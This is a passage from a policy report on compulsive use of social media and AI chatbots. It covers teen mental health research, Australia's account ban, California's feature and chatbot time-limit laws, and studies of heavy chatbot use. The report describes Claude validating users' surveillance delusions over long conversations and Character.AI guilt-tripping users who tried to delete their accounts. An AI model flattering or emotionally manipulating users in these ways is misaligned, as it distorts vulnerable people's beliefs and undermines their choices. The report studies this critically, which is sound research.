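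Vuorre and colleagues (2025) object that these shares were calculated and interpreted wrongly. To see how this could happen, suppose scrolling has no effect on anyone's mood, and 100 teenagers each answer 42 times, the most possible in a week with six questions a day. Chance alone would typically put each teenager's correlation between scrolling and mood about 0.15 above or below zero. If researchers counted everyone above 0.05 as feeling better and everyone below -0.05 as feeling worse, they would wrongly put about 37 teenagers in each group.

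Statistical models can remove some of this noise. Chance tends to produce groups of equal size, so it can't easily explain why 46% felt better and only 10% felt worse in the first study. It could more easily explain the nearly equal groups in the second. Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues report individual effects from -0.30 to 0.35 in *Person-Specific Media Effects*, but the most extreme results are also the most likely to be heavily influenced by chance.

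Longer studies reduce the problem because they collect more answers from each person. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, studied adolescents for 100 days and found that in 13.6% of them, social media helped one part of mental health while harming another. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects overall, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. The first three rely heavily on recommended videos and posts, while people use the other two largely for messages. That fits the idea that continuous feeds are more harmful, but van der Wal and colleagues call the platform comparison exploratory, and the platforms differ in many other ways.

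Diaries of this kind capture short-term changes in mood. A teenager who feels better after an hour of videos at midnight may still be worse off after months of poor sleep. Diaries would also miss a change that affected a whole school, such as friends spending less time together, because it would not vary with how much each student scrolled that day.

### The dispute over average harm

In *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. In *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits the book with helping to inspire Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. California's legislature has since declared that the harm is large enough to affect the mental health of the adolescent population as a whole.

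The Facebook study by Braghieri and colleagues offers some support. They calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They advise caution about this figure, which assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years even though the site and its competitors changed greatly.

Critics doubt that the average harm is large or that it applies to most young people. Valkenburg and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume an average effect holds for every person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls the science on young people and social media addiction "unsettled" in *A.B. 1709* (2026), a letter to California's governor.

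Experiments in which people quit social media for a few weeks also suggest modest average effects. Allcott and colleagues cite one in which four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In another they cite, from 2025, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar measure by about 0.05 standard deviations.

A small average decline in mental health can add many cases of illness. If mental health follows a bell curve and 25% of people are past the threshold for depression, moving everyone 0.05 standard deviations toward that threshold raises the share to about 26.6%. That is about 16 more people in every thousand, though almost no one would notice the change in themselves.

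These experiments may also understate the benefit of everyone quitting, because someone who leaves alone misses out on what their friends are doing. Allcott and colleagues describe research in which people valued social media when asked about it in isolation, but were worse off overall once the researchers counted its effects on non-users. On the other hand, volunteers know they have quit and may report feeling better because they expect to.

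Court decisions add little to this evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, but a verdict in one person's case does not measure harm in a population. The best causal evidence suggests that social media causes young adults a small average harm. It does not show that social media caused most of the rise in depression, and it is weakest for the young teenagers the new laws are meant to protect.

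### Paying people to use social media less

Someone can use social media more than they want to without becoming ill. To test how common this is, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked an app once the user reached its limit.

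| Result | Paid reduction | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use | 56 minutes less (39%) | 22 minutes less (16%) |
| How long it lasted | Still 12 minutes less (8%) six weeks after payments ended | Steady over 12 weeks |
| Change in wellbeing | Up 0.09 standard deviations | Up 0.04, not statistically significant |

People who had been paid to use social media less continued to do so after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. If they had cut back only for the money, their use should have returned to normal straight away. Choosing to set limits is evidence of poor self-control, because someone who could easily stick to a plan would not need an app to enforce it. Limits were optional, and 89% of those with the tool set them. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

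Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results. They used the payments to estimate how readily people cut back when scrolling costs them money, and the reduction that remained afterwards to estimate how strongly use today increases use later. They used the limits to estimate how much people wanted to restrict their own future behaviour. The model implied that the same people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no trouble with self-control.

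That is more than twice the reduction from the limits. One reason is that participants underestimated how much they would use their phones, so they had little reason to set strict limits. Another is that the model includes the habit that builds up from each day's overuse. The 31% is only as reliable as the model, while the 16% fall in use was measured directly in the experiment.

Overuse was widespread but very uneven. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, 10 to 100 minutes for most, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

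The effects on mental health were much less clear. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than intended. Most of the improvement in wellbeing came from better concentration, and neither group had a significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. But the reductions had lasted six weeks at most when the researchers took these measurements.

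Limits worked much better here than in the gambling trial, where prompts to set a deposit limit did not measurably reduce losses. Allcott and colleagues helped participants choose a limit that matched how much they wanted to use each app, and acknowledge that only offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. Their volunteers had also agreed to let researchers monitor their phones, and 40% already wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. Participants were 34 on average and none were under 18, so the results may not apply to teenagers, who might not want limits at all.

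### Prompts and delays

Phones now come with tools for limiting use, such as Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, but most let users override a limit immediately. A short delay might help if the temptation soon passes. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people with the limit tool to versions that let them override a limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or never. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing which version works best.

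TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day, a much weaker limit than a compulsory cap. The prompt reduced their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107, according to a complaint by Kentucky officials that ABC News describes in *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the prompt achieved at most about 3% of the reduction possible with a compulsory cap.

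TikTok may not have wanted the tool to have a large effect. Internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) show that the company judged the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the 1.5-minute result comes from TikTok's own experiment, and the company had no obvious reason to understate the effect.

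Removing a feature such as autoplay or a personalised feed would affect everyone, including people who ignore prompts, but it might also remove something they value. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance to do without from features that are simply entertaining. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a fall in use after a feature is removed would not prove that users are better off. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on telling the two apart.

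Schools can restrict phones for part of the day, much as New South Wales closes gaming machines at night. By May 2026, at least 37 US states had laws or policies limiting phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which such restrictions improved students' wellbeing, academic performance or both. Everyone in the classroom stops using their phone at the same time, so no student has to worry about missing what the others are posting.

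### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The ban covers Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and Reddit. It led to the closure of 4.7 million accounts, according to the California committee's analysis.

That number makes the change look larger than it was. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years and has published results from before the ban and three months after it began.

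| Children under 16 | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

After Australia's under-16 ban, the share of children with a social media account fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only about a twentieth. Most children who already had accounts kept them or opened new ones. Politis reports in *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* that about half of those who kept their accounts said platforms had not checked their age at all. Children also used messaging services and gaming platforms more, possibly as substitutes, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the increase the ban caused.

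Early industry data seemed more encouraging. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) reports that use of the two apps among 13- to 15-year-olds had fallen to a little over 20% by February. eSafety counted children who used any social media platform, even without an account, which could explain much of the gap between the figures.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents just before the ban and again three months later, comparing those just under 16 with those just over it. They found no clear evidence that the ban had reduced use, according to MLex's *Australia's social media ban has little early impact on under-16 use* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds had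 encountered an age check, but most often it only asked them to state their age, according to Switzer, an Australian finance site.

A study of this size could miss a small effect. The comparison may also understate the ban's effect, because teenagers of 15 and 16 share friends and classrooms. If the ban made social media less appealing to the younger group, it may have made it less appealing to the older group too.

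So far, Australia's ban has tested enforcement more than reduced access. Like South Australia's cut in gaming machines, it left most people able to continue as before, so there is little reason to expect better mental health. The ban could help more if platforms enforced it, because children would not have to leave while their friends stayed. The fall in the share who felt they were missing out is a small early sign of this.

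The ban may also have made children's use less visible. eSafety found that parents had become less aware of social media use, particularly by girls and children aged 10 to 12. If children hide their accounts, their parents are less able to help when something goes wrong.

### California's law on addictive features

California's legislature considered a similar account ban in 2026 but chose to restrict platform features instead. The law, AB 1709, prohibits platforms from providing "addictive" features to users under 16. Platforms must either remove those features from these users' accounts or delete the accounts, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). The governor signed the law on 10 September, and it takes effect in January 2027.

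California's new teen social media law defines the features it covers as autoplay and "addictive feeds", which recommend or select posts by other users, and lets the state's attorney general add more. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) also lists endless scroll, but in the law, endless scroll and notifications appear only in the legislature's findings about how platforms hold people's attention. A platform might therefore be able to keep an endless page of posts from friends, as long as it did not choose which ones to show.

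EFF opposed the bill because it thinks the restrictions amount to a ban. It says the definition of an addictive feed covers almost every system that recommends posts, so young people would lose a way to find communities and reach an audience. It argues that this would violate their right to free speech and do the most harm to vulnerable teenagers who lack support offline. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that pushed for the change from an account ban, argues instead that the final version preserves young people's access while making platforms safer.

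Whether EFF is right depends partly on what companies do. If they offer teenagers a version with messages and posts from people they follow, teenagers will lose much less than they would under a ban. If companies decide that version isn't worth building, the law will have the same effect as a ban for anyone who obeys the law.

EFF also objects to age checks because platforms may demand identity documents or face scans from users of all ages, and thieves could steal the data. Australia's experience strengthens this objection, because simply asking children their age did not keep them off social media, so a law that works will probably need more intrusive checks. EFF's claim that bans are ineffective is weaker, since Australia's early results mostly show what happens when platforms do not enforce a ban.

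Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits on 4 November to block the law. Meta argues the law makes the state an editor of online speech, and Google says it overrides parents' choices. An earlier California law lets platforms show personalised feeds to children whose parents consent. A federal judge has again refused to block that earlier law and said algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

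Meta may have to change its products even if AB 1709 fails. In August it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states and to make changes similar to those in the bill, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). If those changes apply across many states, more teenagers will get a less continuous product, but researchers will have fewer places to compare with California.

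## Heavy users of conversational AI

Conversational AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers in ordinary language at any hour, on the same phones people use for betting and social media. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Most people use chatbots as tools, but some talk to them for hours or treat them as friends, partners or therapists.

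If chatbots follow the pattern of gambling, five predictions should hold:

1. Most users come to no serious harm, as with gaming machines.
2. Harm rises with total use, as problem gambling rose with household losses in Australia.
3. Harm is more frequent among people who are already distressed or isolated.
4. Wider access also harms people who were not previously at risk, as betting apps seem to have done among young men.
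5. Conversations without stopping points add risk of their own, as continuous play seems to for people with gambling problems.

The available studies can test these predictions only roughly, because most lasted a few weeks and many relied on what users said about themselves.

### Most users come to no serious harm

Few users report serious problems. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment on chatbots. Participants rated ten statements about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and harms daily life, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average score was 1.62. Only seven people (6.1%) averaged above the midpoint of 3, and nobody averaged 4 or more. These figures may understate the problem, because another 35 people from the experiment did not complete the survey,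 and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who completed it.

A few ChatGPT users produce a disproportionate share of the emotional content, while most use it for tasks or neutral conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Gambling spending is similarly concentrated, but people who confide in a chatbot are not necessarily worse off for it, just as heavy spenders are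 not necessarily problem gamblers.

Serious problems also seem rare in conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for disempowerment, defined as a user ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048% of conversations, the classifiers found signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their values. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

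OpenAI and Anthropic each employed some of the researchers who studied their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the conversations are private.

### From a small share to a number of people

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users can be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users the month it was published, according to a figure cited by Sharma and colleagues. The table multiplies the two.

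| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together, because some people appear in more than one.

These numbers do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots had never existed. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were in crisis, and it may have helped them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

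Detection errors also matter more when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are suicidal, and that a system detects 900 of them but wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users. Although it would wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,600 of the users who are not suicidal, those errors would make up 40% of its flags. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

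The weekly figures could also be too low. Someone in crisis may not mention it to a chatbot, and the number of people affected over a year would be higher than in any one week.

### Whether more use means more harm

People who use chatbots more tend to report more problems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study in which a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, had more signs of problematic use and socialised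 less with other people.

The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, so loneliness could have caused heavy use instead of the other way round. They controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not fully solve the problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT has no effect on their loneliness.

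People randomly assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. If the extra minutes were very harmful, the expressive-voice group should have ended up worse off, but another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned voices or topics. A difference of less than two minutes a day is too small to settle whether extra use is harmful, and the voice could have had effects of its own. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one.

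Taking chatbots away from people who already use them provides better evidence. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Compared with the one-day group, people who quit for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and interacted with more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Quitting had no significant effect on emotional state or broader measures of wellbeing.

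The effect on loneliness is about the same size as the improvement in wellbeing when people quit Facebook for four weeks (0.09), although the two outcomes are different. The effect on loneliness is surprising because 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Quitting reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but no more among people who used AI for longer each day. This is evidence against the idea that every extra hour of use does the same harm.

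The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had quit, which could have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people who depend on it most.

Trials that give people a chatbot have found less evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. In the experiment that preceded the survey by Suh and colleagues, some participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five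 weeks. They became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. A year later, they did not differ significantly from participants who had used AI as they normally would.

Harm may build up too slowly for such trials to detect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who used chatbots socially, 439 of whom completed a second survey. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. But people who used the chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it, so those who continued were not typical users.

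Heavy users are therefore worse off on average, as we would expect from the gambling record, but most of the studies can't establish whether chatbots are the cause. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that chatbots cause some of the loneliness, but only a little in the typical user.

### People who are already distressed or isolated

Sharma and colleagues found that a conversation's potential for disempowerment generally rose with signs that the user was vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In about a quarter of conversations with signs of moderate or severe dependence, the user had no other support or had rejected it. In most of the rest, the user had some support, but with gaps.

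A transcript cannot show who was vulnerable before they started using a chatbot. A user may seem isolated because they ended a relationship on a chatbot's advice the month before.

Participants in Suh and colleagues' study had also answered questions about loneliness in 2024. Their loneliness then had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), while their loneliness at the time of the second survey had a moderate one (0.29). An earlier mental health condition did not predict problematic use either. But in a sample of 114, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, and many of the people with mental health conditions had dropped out. The researchers call the result inconclusive, so their data don't fully support their warning that focusing on vulnerable and lonely people is probably inaccurate.

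People's reasons for using AI were a better guide to problematic use than how often they used it. Those who had used it for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties had a correlation of 0.69 with problematic use, compared with 0.44 for frequency of use. Part of that gap may come from the survey questions, since the original scale treats using ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use. The researchers also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so for this correlation they cannot tell which came first.

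Doctors have described some severe cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After he began treatment for psychosis, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI. His delusions began before this change, so it cannot have caused them, but it may have made them harder to treat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors rather than the primary cause.

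Case reports cannot show how often this happens. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. Stronger evidence would come from medical records that show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms, and how often similar patients who did not use chatbots became ill.

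### People who were not previously at risk

Online betting and Facebook reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare people who had access with people who did not. ChatGPT opened to the public in most countries at once, which makes it much harder to find people who wanted to use it but could not.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence that chatbots affect people who do not seek company from them. Most participants wanted help with tasks, yet they became slightly less lonely when they stopped using chatbots. This is far from serious harm, but as with social media, a small average change could push some more people past the threshold for a serious problem.

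Practical use may also lead to emotional use. In the survey by Suh and colleagues, people who had been keener to use AI for practical purposes, such as learning, reported somewhat more problematic use a year later. Using AI for emotional purposes statistically accounted for nearly all of that link. The researchers did not ask about emotional use in 2024, so these people may already have been using AI that way. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of an online forum for people with AI partners, where several members had started with practical tasks and become attached without meaning to.

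Young adults describe a dependence on chatbots that has no close equivalent in gambling. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and felt that their abilities had weakened as a result. This could happen to capable people with no history of mental health problems, but the survey did not test whether anyone's abilities had declined.

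Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated and found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot explain all of the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

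A rise in reported mental health conditions can be misleading on its own. In the sample followed by Suh and colleagues, 25 people reported a condition in 2025 that they had not reported in 2024, while only two stopped reporting one. Yet neither the amount of AI use nor problematic use was associated with having a condition in 2025.

Wider access to chatbots has plausibly harmed some people who would otherwise have been fine. The evidence for this is much weaker than for betting apps, where harm rose sharply among young men after the law changed.

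### Conversations without stopping points

A conversation with a chatbot has no natural end. Every message gets a reply, and the reply may contain a question that invites another message. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers talking to AI over real people, the chatbot encourages human contact, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. The question could help the person understand their behaviour, but it also keeps the conversation going.

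Each spin of a slot machine is independent of the last, while a chatbot's reply can build on the whole conversation so far. In conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found a common loop in which the user looks for validation, the chatbot provides it, and the user builds on the answer. In one group of conversations, people who suspected that someone was watching them asked questions such as "am I crazy?" Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof of a conspiracy, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Most conversations that could distort beliefs escalated in this way.

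People seeking reassurance about personal decisions repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the answer. Most of these conversations stayed at about the same level of risk instead of escalating.

The loops show how a long conversation can go wrong, but not that length is the cause, since someone with an elaborate delusion has more to talk about. Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in part of their analysis. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 1% of conversations with ten messages and 18% of those with 200.

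Safeguards may also work less well in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists such conversations among the areas where the company was trying to strengthen its safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. This suggests that a developer can reduce the danger without cutting conversations short. However, OpenAI says that risks that become clear only over time remain difficult to recognise.

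In the survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues, people who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than other respondents did. The ease of starting a conversation may therefore matter as well as the difficulty of ending one, but the survey cannot separate the two. A proper test would randomly assign some people a chatbot that pauses or ends long conversations, which none of these studies did. This prediction has the least direct evidence of the five.

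### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Some people describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums and identified three types of addiction, which centre on fictional scenarios ("escapist roleplay"), a relationship with the chatbot ("pseudosocial companion") and the pursuit of information ("epistemic rabbit hole"). They trace the dependence to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Reported symptoms included conflict with the rest of users' lives and relapse after trying to stop, both established signs of behavioural addiction.

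The researchers searched for posts about addictive use, so the study cannot show how common such use is, but it is good evidence that some people feel unable to stop. Shen and colleagues cite critics who say there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired daily functioning to call this an addiction. Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should not treat ordinary behaviour as an illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people.

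Questionnaires have not settled the dispute. On existing scales, the young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent. The scales may miss real dependence, or people may use "dependent" loosely to mean that they rely on something. Suh and colleagues left out two questions from the original scale of problematic use because another part of their survey covered similar ground. Those questions, about distress when ChatGPT is unavailable and failed attempts to cut back, are close to what most people mean by addiction.

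The World Health Organization's manual of diseases recognises gaming disorder. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the diagnosis requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued gaming despite negative consequences, typically for 12 months. A similar standard for chatbots would exclude a programmer who uses one for eight hours a day at work, but could include someone who uses one for two hours a night, keeps trying to stop and is losing their job over it. Until researchers have tested such a standard, "problematic use" is the more accurate term.

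### Where the comparison with gambling fails

The longer someone plays a slot machine, the more money they can expect to lose. Chatbot users place no bets, and an hour with a chatbot may save them several hours of work. Time is therefore a much worse measure of harm for chatbots than for gambling. A limit on hours would restrict a student learning algebra as much as one avoiding their friends.

Chatbots can also provide comfort when nobody else is available. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgemental. The discussions also included reports of emotional dependence and unreliable mental health advice.

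In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) give the example of a teenager at 2 a.m. with a secret that feels impossible to tell another person. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had labelled as relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to practise difficult conversations, but also attachments that disrupted their schoolwork and social lives. They also described feeling guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.

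New South Wales shuts down its gaming machines at 4am because most people still playing then are at risk. Some people talking to a chatbot at that hour are also at risk, but shutting it down could take away their only support until morning.

A slot machine can display a helpline number, while a chatbot can respond to what a person has just said and suggest where to get help. OpenAI reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model gave suitable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. These are the company's own tests, and the clinicians it consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. OpenAI also sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. It faces lawsuits related to mental health, which a court has combined into a single proceeding in California.

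The same ability to adapt can make a chatbot agree too readily, which is known as sycophancy. Unlike a slot machine's odds, a chatbot's answers can depend on what the user believes. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users gave lower ratings than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, often because they had come to regret it.

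A company that trained a chatbot to maximise such ratings could end up rewarding answers that please people but mislead them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training. Its scores neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers by much, so such training could cause this harm but would not inevitably do so.

Developers can also change a chatbot for everyone at once, whereas Norway had to remove thousands of machines from shops and bus stations. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update reduced unsuitable answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But sudden changes can hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. Namvarpour and colleagues found that platform changes and service interruptions affected how much control users had over these relationships. Some earlier research they cite describes such changes as feeling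 like disruptions to a relationship.

### How pricing affects the incentive to prolong use

A casino earns more on average the longer people play, but whether a chatbot company earns more from longer use depends on how it charges. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent to produce. A subscriber who sends 200 messages a month leaves the company with $18, while one who sends 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. Such a company has no direct reason to prolong each conversation, but it does want to keep people subscribed, and someone who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel.

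Now suppose the chatbot is free and advertisers pay two cents per message. Each additional message earns the company one cent after costs, so the company gains from longer conversations much as a casino gains from longer play. The company would earn the same by charging users two cents a message, but users would then have a reason to stop. These prices are invented, and a real company may also want heavy use for other reasons, such as attracting investors.

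Companies that charge a monthly fee can still exploit users' attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that subscriptions and limits on a companion's memory can turn emotional dependence into economic dependence, since a user may have to keep paying to preserve the relationship. Companies can also make leaving feel like a loss. In 2025, Character.AI, a companion service, warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to Shen and colleagues. A flat fee may therefore give companies less reason to prolong each conversation but still a strong reason to stop people from quitting.

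## California's time limits for children using chatbots, and earlier limits on online games

From July 2027, California will limit how long children can talk to companion chatbots, regardless of how companies charge for them. The governor signed the limits into law on 10 September 2026 as part of SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. The closest precedents are South Korea's and China's limits on children's online gaming.

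### What Adam's Law requires

The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must give them four default settings:

- A continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- Total use of all the company's companion chatbots can be no more than two hours a day.
- The chatbot sends no push notifications.
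- The chatbot does not draw on past conversations in new ones, a feature the law calls persistent conversational memory.

The time limits are the same for a 17-year-old as for a 10-year-old, because the exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds concern only memory. These older teenagers can continue an old conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. A company can also turn memory on for them by default if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from weakening, for example by keeping the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

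Only a parent can change these settings, and the company must let parents adjust each one. Parents can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. If no parent's account is linked to the child's account, the defaults stay in place.

The law does not define how long a break must last before a new session begins. If five minutes is enough, a child could use both hours almost back to back, and the daily limit would matter much more than the hourly one.

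General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can plausibly count as companions under California's definition, which covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition exempts customer service bots and video game characters, among others.

Companies must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. To determine age, they use the age bracket supplied by the user's operating system or app store or, failing that, an age determination made under another California law. Companies that treat every user as a child can change an account's time limits only once they actually know that the user is an adult, so an adult who has not shown their age could lose access after an hour.

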